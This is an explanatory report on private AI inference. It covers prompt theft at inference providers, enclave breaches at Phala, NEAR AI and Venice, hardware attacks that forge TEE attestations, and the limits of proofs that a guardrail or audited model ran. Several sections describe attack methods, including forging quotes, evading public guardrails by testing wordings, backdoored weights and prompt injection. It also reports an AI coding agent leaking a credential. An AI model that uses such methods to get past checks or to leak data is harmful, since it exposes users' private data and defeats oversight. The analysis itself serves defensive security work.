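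Attackers used secrets that Dragos had sent to three hosting companies, and none of the companies knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, someone stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran. That suggests the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's system.

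In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests used zero data retention (ZDR), a setting under which a provider promises not to keep prompts or responses after handling them. ZDR does not stop a thief from copying a prompt as it arrives.

A customer of an ordinary provider can check only the web certificate, which was presumably valid throughout. The study also offers little evidence about altered answers, because a canary only detects someone who reads a prompt and uses what is in it. A thief who copied prompts but did not use the secrets would have gone unnoticed, so there may have been more than three breaches.

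#### Requests that went somewhere else

Some of Dragos's other findings relate more directly to who answers a request. The team traced about 2,000 routes from gateways to models, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify. One gateway was quietly sending some of its traffic to a marketplace where individuals resell access to models. Some of those sellers recorded the prompts and tried the passwords in them. The gateway's operator told Dragos it had stopped the forwarding.

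One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. That would make the clinic's 2,000-token input in the earlier billing example 50% longer, and the clinic wouldn't know what instructions the extra text contained. An attested gateway that accepts only verified upstreams should refuse to forward a letter to a reseller without an enclave.

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it didn't name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened them in about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models triggered the same visits, so the lab must have received those prompts too. A customer who chose an American host could therefore have been wrong about who handled the request.

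On 24 November the Chinese company MiniMax published a notice about similar behaviour. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. It had since switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses. It said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

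### How OpenRouter responded

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026), the gateway OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. It had also withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's version of one model), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected.

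By 1 December OpenRouter had still not named the three providers. KBY Technologies noted that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had said whether these were the three that Dragos found breached. Miller, relying on a post on X, writes that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. Together AI, another host, disclosed a leak with a different cause. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent put a credential into public code. An outsider used the credential to download customers' prompts that the company had saved from software testing, along with five of the researchers' planted credentials. The theft wouldn't have affected anyone's answers, because the prompts were stored copies.

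OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually, and it is checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. Providers must pass validation before an endpoint regains its ZDR status. These measures should make it harder for a provider to leak prompts unnoticed, but one could still pass every canary test while running a smaller model than the customer asked for.

### Six cases involving enclaves

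The remaining cases all involve services that use protected hardware. In the table, "strict client" means a client that checks the quote and the keys and accepts only measurements that someone has reviewed.

| Case | Would a strict client have refused to send? | Who could have altered an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Phala's breach, November 2026 | Probably, depending on what the bypass mode switched off | Possibly the attacker |
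| Phala's development software on RedPill, May 2026 | Yes, if its list left out development versions | The operator |
| Phala's cloud, June 2026 | Probably | The attacker, on about 100 customers' machines |
| NEAR AI's breach, November 2026 | No | The attacker, on one server |
| Venice's encrypted mode | No | Possibly Venice, or someone who had broken into its servers |
| WhatsApp, before launch | No | An insider at Meta, or an attacker who controlled the host |

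### Phala: a protection that was switched off

Phala's appearance among the removed providers is surprising because it runs models only in enclaves. Miller argues that a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft that Dragos detected. But the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the enclave didn't protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that some of Phala's production traffic was passing through software in a bypass mode.

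The clinic's checks might have caught the problem, depending on what the mode switched off. If traffic bypassed the enclave, the key on the connection wouldn't have matched a valid quote, and the client would not have sent the letter. If the mode was a setting inside the enclave, the client would have needed a list of reviewed configurations to detect it.

Most of the people affected couldn't have made either check. Most of Phala's traffic came from OpenRouter, which sent it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month up to 11 November and has sent nothing since. These users' software connected only to OpenRouter, so OpenRouter would have had to make the checks for them.

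The canaries show that somebody read prompts. An attacker in that position might also have been able to change the answers, but would have needed the gateway's signing key to forge a valid receipt.

Three removals are far too few to show that enclaves make a provider less safe. One of the three removed providers had enclaves, which looks like a lot because, as Miller points out, such providers carry at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic.

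#### Development software on RedPill

In May 2026, the registry *Is private inference real yet?* found a development version of the operating system, with remote login for the operator, on Phala's machines. This may have been unrelated to November's bypass mode, but in both cases Phala had left settings meant for developers on machines that served customers.

An operator with administrator access to a virtual machine can usually do anything in it. Phala's staff could have read the clinic's letter and changed the summary, and could probably have signed the result with any keys the machine held. The registry reported that they had this access but gave no evidence that anyone had used it.

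A client with a strict list could have rejected the machines, but it would then have had no model to use, because every model Phala hosted ran on the same version. *Is private inference real yet?* concluded that no client-side check could fix this. Phala could easily have fixed it by switching to the production version, which has no remote login and required no change to the applications' configuration. As of the May snapshot, it had not done so.

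### Phala's cloud: an attack that changed the measurements

Phala also rents out enclaves in which customers run their own programs. On 31 May and 1 June 2026, an attacker changed the start-up scripts on about 100 of these machines to extract their secrets. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) traces the breach to a missing ownership check in the cloud service's control interface, parts of which let one customer change another customer's machine. An AI coding assistant had helped write the code, and neither Phala's tests nor its reviewers caught the omission.

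Phala states that the hardware and the chain of attestation were unaffected. That seems right, but it would not have protected the machines' users, who could have received a genuine attestation quote from a machine with a malicious script on it.

However, the quote would have been different. According to the registry, Phala's system measures start-up scripts of this kind, so the attacker's change should have altered the compose hash. A client with a list of approved hashes would then have refused to connect. In practice, a customer noticed something odd about 16 hours after the first unauthorised change, before Phala's own monitoring did.

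The attacker could also access keys that Phala's key server had issued to customers' programs. If a program signed its answers with one of these keys, the attacker could have used the key to sign fake answers on any computer, and they would have looked genuine to anyone unaware of the theft. Phala reported that secrets were exposed but reported no forged signatures. Machines that got their keys through the blockchain-based key service were unaffected because the faulty code couldn't reach them.

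Phala fixed the fault an hour after the customer's message and restored the original scripts. In its *Security incident notice* (2026), issued the same day, Phala told affected customers to replace the machines and change every secret stored on them. The company has since added an automatic test that rejects any new code without the ownership check. It also plans live alerts and a log showing customers the changes to their own machines. Without such a log, a customer like the clinic depends on the operator to report changes.

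### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the measured program

In the Phala cases, a careful enough client had something to notice. At NEAR AI the approved software was itself at fault.

According to Miller, an attacker broke into one of NEAR's model servers between 6 and 8 November 2026. The attacker got in through functions of the serving program SGLang that NEAR had left without a password. A second flaw, in NEAR's own proxy, had exposed those functions to the outside. The attacker could then run code inside the enclave.

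NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says what the attacker could reach from there:

- requests passing through the server on 8 November, including those sent in confidential mode;
- account details of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product NEAR had already retired;
- chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't use enclaves;
- two customers' API keys, which had appeared in logs.

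NEAR found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files.

The clinic's software would have detected nothing wrong on that server, because the attacker had exploited the approved program without replacing it. The processor and GPU were genuine, the keys belonged to the enclave, and the measurement matched a release NEAR had published.

This case also comes closest to a forged output. Someone who can run code next to the model can presumably edit a summary before the machine signs it, or have a different model write it. The signature would still be valid, and so would any receipt from a gateway in front of the machine, because the gateway would record whatever answer the machine sent. NEAR reported that the attacker could have observed requests. NEAR didn't report any altered answers.

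Signatures made on that server during the attack still verify today. If the clinic had kept one as evidence for a regulator, it would have to treat that signature with suspicion, and would need to know which server had answered and when the attack began. NEAR's report mentions one server and one day, whereas Miller gives a period of up to three days. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), NEAR had not said by 10 November whether it had contacted the people whose requests went through the server, or whether the server had handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses a model hosted by NEAR.

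NEAR AI replaced its credentials, installed a fix on all its model servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. It acknowledged that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". It now says it will analyse the serving software as rigorously as the enclave.

After the fix, strict clients can drop the old configuration's hash from their lists and refuse any machine that still runs the vulnerable version. This protects them only once somebody has discovered the flaw.

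### Venice: a key outside the encryption

KTibow, the researcher who warned about inserted instructions, also reported a flaw in Venice's encrypted mode. The client sends the key for encrypting answers unencrypted, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites. An insider, or someone who had broken into Venice, could therefore put a different key there and read the answer. Miller adds that NEAR AI designed the message format and that Phala kept it for older clients.

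The clinic's checks on the enclave would all succeed, because the enclave is genuine and the letter reached it encrypted. But the enclave would encrypt the summary for the wrong reader. Venice tells customers that only the enclave can decrypt their prompts. The flaw affects the answers, but a summary of a patient's letter reveals much of the letter.

Someone who could read answers in the way KTibow described may also be able to change them. Anyone can encrypt a message to a public key, so whoever had intercepted the summary could edit it, encrypt it to the clinic's real key and send it on. The client would decrypt the edited summary as usual unless it also checked the source. Venice's enclaves can sign their responses, and the client could detect the edit by verifying a signature over the summary's text. A better design would put the client's key inside the encrypted part of the request,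 where Venice's server couldn't replace it.

Programmers who relied on Venice's guidance might never have checked the enclave. In May 2026 the registry found that the instructions Venice publishes for AI agents misnamed the encryption method, linked to a page that didn't exist and included none of the usual verification steps. An agent that followed them would have trusted whatever key it received first, which the registry called a "backdoor by inattention".

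### WhatsApp: what the measurement left out

Meta had Trail of Bits audit WhatsApp's private inference before the launch, and it is the only one of these companies whose serious faults were found before customers depended on the system. As discussed earlier, the audit found that Meta's machines read a configuration file after the measurement, that the firmware version was not verified, and that an attacker could reuse attestation reports. Each of these faults could let the client's check succeed when it should have failed.

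The auditors found a similar gap in how the machines start. The host gives each virtual machine a description of its hardware, but the measurement didn't cover that description. A malicious host could have listed fake devices with access to protected memory and used them to steal messages or keys. Trail of Bits was mainly concerned with privacy, but such a device could also write to memory, so the host could presumably have changed a summary too without invalidating the attestation.

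Meta now uses a start-up program that verifies the hardware description, so tampering changes the measurement. The company now also restricts what the configuration file may contain and rejects settings that would load extra code.

Of the 28 issues, Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each in the published audit. Meta therefore fixed all eight high-severity issues at least in part.

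Trail of Bits attributes many of the faults to a lack of negative testing, or checking what happens when a component misbehaves or somebody sends malicious data. Phala's breach in June fits this explanation. Its faulty interface had passed testing because the tests included a request from an owner, which worked, but none from a stranger.

### Who checks the code?

Few companies that sell private inference have had an audit like WhatsApp's. According to Miller, the only professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted mode is zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack. An audit of dstack wouldn't normally have covered the SGLang flaw that let the attacker into NEAR's server, because SGLang is a separate project. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report faults) for this software.

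Volunteers do most of the checking. They collect the attestation evidence, read the public code and look for ways the host's operator could change what runs, or what it can reach, without changing the attestation. They have found many problems this way, including the development software on RedPill and the earlier bypass at Phala. Outsiders can't check an ordinary provider like this, because there is no public code or measurement to read. Dragos had to send two million prompts to learn that three providers were leaking.

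#### A warning that nobody connected

Reviews by teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, show how good this work can be and how it can fall short. Since July 2026 teemoon has reviewed every software image that NEAR has released, dozens in all. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only NEAR's proxy stood between those functions and the outside world.

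Both observations were correct and had been public for weeks before the attack. But the reviewers didn't realise that one of the functions could run code, and they missed the flaw in the proxy. Miller quotes teemoon as saying that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain". NEAR's configurations still had no password in November.

Nobody is obliged to act on an entry in a public review. A bug bounty might have helped by giving someone a reason to find out how much harm the missing password could do, and by giving NEAR a report it had to answer.

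Several reviewers can also miss the same flaw. At least four volunteer reviews since March had covered the code containing Venice's key-handling flaw before KTibow reported it. One was Miller's own, and two were by Bednar, the auditor who found that Venice's route didn't block requests after a failed check. Going by the number of reviews, the clinic might have thought this code was among the better-tested parts of the field.

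#### What a good rating covers

In May the registry gave NEAR AI the higher of its two ratings, assuming the customer used a strict client such as Hermes Agent. Phala's models on RedPill got the lower rating. Six months later, an attacker was running code inside one of NEAR AI's enclaves.

NEAR's rating may still have been right. *Is private inference real yet?* assesses whether an operator could secretly change the software or has left itself a way in, and whether customers can see updates, and NEAR did reasonably well on those points. Finding an exploitable bug in SGLang is a different and much bigger task. Coding agents did well at auditing AEGIS, but a full serving program has far more code.

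AI tools may make such reviews practical for volunteers. They also help attackers, and Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted exploits against companies that run models. A reviewer has to find every serious flaw in each new release, because an attacker needs only one combination of flaws that works.

The clinic could at least ask a provider which parts and versions of its system auditors have examined, and what the provider did about their findings. A review of the enclave's operating system does not test the serving program. The clinic could also follow Moore's advice and plant its own canaries, such as a fake password in an invented patient's letter. If anyone tried the password, the clinic would know that somebody had read the letter, but not where along the route.

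## Can the hardware's own signature be forged?

In all the breaches described so far, the processors' signatures were genuine, and the faults were in the software or in what the measurement left out. The clinic relies on these signatures because making one requires a secret key that is supposed never to leave the processor maker's hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

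### What a stolen key makes possible

Each Intel server processor has a provisioning key, for which Intel issues a certificate. The processor uses this key to certify a second key, the attestation key, which signs the quotes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that Intel's TDX and its older SGX, which protects parts of programs, depend on the same provisioning key.

Someone who copies the provisioning key can create their own attestation key, certify it and use it to sign any quote on any computer. To fool the clinic, they would put the approved measurement, the clinic's nonce and a hash of their own connection key in the quote. The quote would pass all the clinic's comparisons, and its certificates would lead back to Intel, even though no enclave was running.

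The forger could then read the letter, answer it with a small model and sign a receipt with a key listed in the forged quote. If the forged quote came from the model's machine instead, an honest gateway would accept it and sign a receipt recording that the upstream had passed. A weight commitment wouldn't help, because the forger can copy the measurement that covers it.

Stored evidence also becomes less convincing, because a thief could backdate both quotes and receipts. A provider could then claim that an answer it had signed was forged.

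Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate, and a careful client checks for revocation. But somebody has to tell Intel about the theft, and an operator who took the key from its own server has no reason to report it.

### The memory attacks of 2025

A server's memory modules sit outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it stores there. On the affected systems, this encryption is deterministic, meaning the same value stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they are without decrypting the data directly. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies this deterministic encryption as the root cause of the 2025 attacks. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger protection, but for at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version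 supports up to a terabyte.

The attacker watches the encrypted traffic by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a dishonest operator already has.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the first of the two key thefts, which worked on SGX servers with older DDR4 memory. The researchers used a forged quote to join the Secret Network blockchain's test network and received a secret that its enclaves share.

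Phala (2025) responded on the day of the disclosure, 30 September, by dropping SGX. Its cloud service already used TDX, which Phala described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, Chuang and Seto's team published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted a key from a fully updated TDX server with DDR5 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes. The team forged a quote with nonsensical measurements that still received Intel's highest trust status. A client with a list of approved measurements would have rejected that quote, but the team could just as easily have filled in approved ones.

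TEE.fail also extracted a signing key on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, but the key came from a program inside a protected virtual machine and was not the one that signs AMD's attestation reports. This could be just as harmful to the clinic. Someone with access to the gateway's server might copy the gateway's receipt-signing key the same way, and every quote from the server would still be genuine.

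#### A GPU report from another computer

The team also tested dstack, the software that Phala's enclaves run on. With a forged TDX quote, the team could present another computer's Nvidia GPU attestation as its own. It then ran two applications without enclave protection, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

Only the measured program on the CPU links a GPU's report to the machine that runs the model. A forged CPU quote breaks that link, so Chuang and colleagues didn't need to steal a key from Nvidia, and they don't report stealing one.

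### How the chip makers responded

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that its protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise says that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigations.

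Companies sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and the company released firmware fixes for it in December 2025. Memory encryption is much harder to change than firmware because it is part of the chip.

Intel and AMD designed these protections for data centres whose owners keep intruders out. But many companies sell enclaves to people who don't want to trust the operator, and some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid quote, wherever it is. The attacks are much more serious for these uses than for a bank renting a server from a large cloud company.

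In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that existing SGX machines will have support into the early 2030s. Dropping SGX doesn't repair the servers already in use. TDX quotes currently depend on two small SGX enclaves, so Intel will presumably need a new way to sign those quotes.

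### Forging a measurement without stealing the key

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a genuine Intel chip sign a false measurement. Their interposer, built from $159 of parts, discards selected writes to DDR5 memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

The attacker starts a virtual machine running any program they like. They drop selected writes to gain access to the protected record that TDX keeps about that machine, then replace its launch measurement with an approved program's. When a client asks for evidence, the hardware signs the false value. The team reports changing only the launch measurement, but it could write to the whole record, so it could probably have changed the registers that hold Phala's compose hash too.

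This attack presumably needs the altered server each time, whereas a stolen key works on any computer. But revoking stolen keys doesn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't require stealing a key.

The same access let the team read a victim's virtual machine by switching it into debugging mode, but this worked only under TDX's default memory protection. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. The team then restored the original data, so a client that checks for debugging mode would find nothing wrong afterwards. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

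The attacker needs only one brief visit to install the interposer, and can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install it, or that someone could tamper with the server during delivery. A government could also compel access.

On AMD systems, a dishonest host may be able to forge attestation reports without opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* and *Mior* (2026) describe two attacks that do this using only software, so physical security such as guards and locks does not prevent them.

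### Why does the server's location matter?

A quote shows what kind of processor signed it, but not who can open the server. The Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can start it on a TDX server in a basement and get a quote that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. The relay attacks on connections exploit a similar gap. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) traces them to the protocol's focus on software rather than on the server's location.

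The clinic mainly needs to know whether anyone who would gain from cheating has physical access to the hardware. A gateway operator could save money by substituting a cheaper model. If it owns the server, it can install an interposer itself. If it rents the server from Amazon, it would need help from someone inside Amazon, and Amazon would gain little from changing the clinic's summary and would risk its reputation.

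*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same economic argument when it treats the data centre as a neutral third party. The argument seems reasonable for model substitution, but it is weaker against a rogue employee, who may not care about the company's reputation, or a government that can order the company to cooperate.

No operator can rule out physical access completely, but large cloud companies can make it very difficult for outsiders. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. Proving to a distant user that a particular enclave is inside such a building is a separate problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what the main providers could offer:

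| Where the enclave runs | Evidence of location | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Amazon signs the attestation itself | The user must trust Amazon, including its staff with physical access |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft certifies the key that signs for the virtual machine | The hardware's launch measurement covers Microsoft's own layer, which outsiders can't match to its public source |
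| Google Cloud, ordinary TDX or AMD virtual machines | None signed by Google | A quote from elsewhere can look the same |
| OVH, OpenMetal and similar hosts | None signed by the host | The gateway may know where its server is but can't prove it to the user |
| Phala's cloud | Human witnesses | The user depends on the witnesses' judgement |

Google also offers a more restricted service, Confidential Space, which runs customers' containers and issues tokens signed by Google.

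The gateways from OpenGradient and AEGIS run on AWS Nitro, so their users get Amazon's signature, which no one could forge with a stolen Intel key. But Nitro doesn't use memory encryption to keep out an Amazon insider. The clinic would be relying on Amazon for the isolation, the signature and the physical security of the data center.

One reader of the essay asked whether its advice amounted to simply trusting the big cloud companies. The author replied that physical custody is what their endorsement adds. The enclave still reduces the number of companies the clinic has to trust. The clinic no longer needs to trust the gateway's operator with the letter, as long as it trusts the company that guards the server and somebody has reviewed the code.

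### Proof of Cloud

Through Proof of Cloud, several companies are trying to list which processors are in secure facilities. A client could check the processor identifier in a quote against the list and refuse any machine that isn't on it. A key stolen from a second-hand server would then be useless unless that server was listed.

The design has three levels. At the first level, people verify that a provider controls a particular machine. The second adds cryptographic evidence from the data centre's hardware, and the third adds continuous monitoring. According to the essay, only the first level was operating.

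On the day TEE.fail became public, Phala (2025) said there was "no feasible path" for the attack on its servers, which were in professionally managed data centres. It also said anyone could confirm the physical location of every node through Proof of Cloud. According to the essay, the project's website did accept quotes for checking, through services run by Phala and another member, Nillion, but the promised public register had no interface for looking up a machine.

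A user who finds that a processor is approved can't easily see who inspected it, when, or what they found. An inspector may have visited the right building and still missed an interposer, or someone may have installed one the following week. A project member may also be vouching for machines it earns money from. The approvals may still be right, but the clinic has to rely on a judgement it can't examine. Checking processors one at a time is slow, so the method will be hard to extend to large numbers of machines.

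Other operators use lists too. Flashbots, which runs the blockchain service BuilderNet, says the attacks don't affect it because its operators may use only approved clouds, and it also checks their network addresses. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls beyond a valid quote or added them afterwards.

### Tying an enclave to the data centre

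Cryptographic evidence could replace some of the witnesses' work. Rezabek and Kilbourn's team combines the enclave's quote with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine started. Intel vouches for the processor and the cloud company for the TPM.

Two genuine quotes don't prove that both came from the same server. An operator could take the TPM's quote from a guarded data centre and the enclave's from a machine at home. The Data Center Execution Assurance design therefore compares the start-up measurements in the two quotes. It also locks the TPM's signing key to the approved state of the host's software. A firmware match alone isn't enough, because many machines run the same firmware.

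Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX and proved that the design prevents such combinations, given certain assumptions. One is that the cloud company protects the server and certifies its TPM honestly. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's system, which lacks comparable registers for recording what happens after launch.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. The company that controls a server signs the processor's identifier, and the client checks this signature alongside the quote. A host such as OVH could then prove to the clinic that it has custody of the machine, which would help gateways that don't use the largest clouds. If the owner resets the processor's identity after a suspected theft, the old endorsement stops working. Intel had published the specification, but according to the essay, the tools were not ready and AMD had announced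 no equivalent.

The signature shows only that the host claims custody. An operator that owns its building could endorse its own server and then open it, so the clinic still has to decide which hosts to believe.

### Using more than one operator

The clinic could also send the same request to several operators and compare their answers. Suppose there are three, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of running a compromised machine. All three would be compromised with probability

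0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

If at least one is honest, its answer may reveal a false answer from the others. Answers normally vary, so the comparison has to allow for that, for example by scoring each answer with a trusted copy of Llama.

Privacy gets worse, because every operator's machine handles the letter. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1 percent.

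The clinic might accept that for a public document to get a better chance of catching a false answer. But it would do better to send a patient's letter to one operator whose hardware it has good reason to trust.

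## Does a verified answer come from a model that behaves as promised?

If the hardware is sound and every check passes, the clinic knows that Meta's weights produced the summary from the letter it sent. It doesn't know whether the summary is any good. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a program's hash as "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee", and the same is true of the hash of a model's weights. Several things remain unknown:

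- Whether the answer is true. Llama can leave out an allergy or invent one, which is why AEX disclaims any proof of truth.
- Whether the model is safe. The attested models that Phala sells include versions of GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled "Uncensored", which usually means that they refuse fewer requests. A receipt for a dangerous answer from one of them would be perfectly accurate.
- Whether training left hidden behaviour. Someone who plants text in the training data may be able to teach a model to act normally until it meets a certain phrase. The weight hash would cover that behaviour along with everything else.
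- Whether the text it read steered it. The patient's letter could contain a line telling any AI to omit the allergies, a trick known as prompt injection. The request hash would match, because the clinic itself sent the line.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to 4 bits, in an AWS Nitro enclave and gave it 500 questions from MMLU. It answered 51.4 percent correctly. In a separate test with toxic messages, it produced toxic output in 2.4 percent of cases. Under the team's protocol, a user who asked one of the failed questions could have received the same wrong answer with a valid attestation of the model, the prompt and the response. The enclave didn't cause these failures, since the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU also got many questions wrong, scoring 58.9 percent, and produced toxic output slightly more often.

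### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever breaks its rules. Developers who put an AI agent online may say that they use one, but users can't see whether they do. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, let a developer prove it without revealing the agent:

1. The developer places a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, f, and starts f in a Nitro enclave. The measurement m covers both.
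2. Only then does f load the developer's private agent, so m doesn't depend on the agent.
3. The agent can reach a language model only through a small server in the enclave, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. For a request x and a response r, the enclave returns a signed attestation containing m and d = H(x, r).

The user computes the expected m from the public code, checks Amazon's signature and recomputes d. If everything matches, r went through that guardrail. The team tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. In 210 trials, they altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response, and verification correctly failed every time.

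| Task | Without an enclave | With proof-of-guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing a response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check by Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing a response in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34 percent, although the four increases in the table average 30. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one that could run the agent alone, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory.

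#### What the proof doesn't cover

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content in their test, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81 percent of false statements but wrongly rejected 39 percent of true ones.

A dishonest developer can also evade the guardrail. Because the guardrail's code is public, the developer can privately test different wordings until one gets through. The team's example is a financial news agent that presents valid proofs while giving false advice. If f has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, and advise users to insist on guardrails that the research community rates highly.

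In the prototype, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside server that the enclave reached through OpenRouter, so the attestation shows that the enclave requested a safety verdict but not which model produced it. The team leaves users to decide whether to trust such services. In the version built for the messaging app Telegram, d covers the response but not the question, so someone could present "Yes, that's safe" as the reply to a different question.

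Loki would also be a poor choice for the clinic. It checks claims by searching the web, which presumably has no record of the patient's allergy, and the searches could send medical details outside the enclave.

### Tying a test score to the weights

An auditor can test the model beforehand and attach the score to its weights, instead of screening each answer. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol does this in an enclave that works like the clean room Tinfoil describes. The enclave runs the auditor's secret test on the developer's secret weights, signs a record of the result and posts it to a public log. A second enclave later serves the model, and loads only weights that match the record.

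Let w be the hash of the tested weights, t the hash of the test and s the score. The evaluation record contains

(w, t, s).

A receipt for a live answer a to a question q could contain

(w′, H(q), H(a)).

The model that wrote a is the one that scored s on test t if both signatures are valid, somebody has reviewed both measured programs, and w = w′.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces both kinds of record, each with a hash of the weights. The system runs on an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100 and adds less than 11 percent to the time of common operations. Schnabl and colleagues had to run their enclave on ordinary processors, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a GPU.

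Phala's receipts could support this link without containing a score. The clinic would follow the session number to the provider's evidence, find the weight hash in the measured configuration, and look for a published evaluation that lists the same hash. This might work for a model on Tinfoil's machines, but it would fail wherever the provider's evidence leaves out the weights. The evidence and the evaluation would also have to use the same kind of hash, because Tinfoil's root hash differs from a plain SHA-256 hash of the same files.

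A model's test score may not hold under a different system prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore includes the system prompt in the signed record of each answer. Its model hash also covers an adapter trained to make the model more robust. This proves that the adapter was part of the model, but only tests can show how well the adapter works.

Chantasantitam and colleagues can also attest which dataset and settings produced a set of weights. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour would then know which data to search, but would still have to recognise any text planted to cause it. The team tested the attestation on a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million weights.

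#### Google's double-blind evaluation

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, in an enclave. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI institute that used only public material.

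*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which each side had to approve the other's code before it ran. A side could black out secret parts if software confirmed that they used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. But Gemini relied on Google's own functions, so the evaluators couldn't inspect or restrict all of its code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's services sign and verify the attestation.

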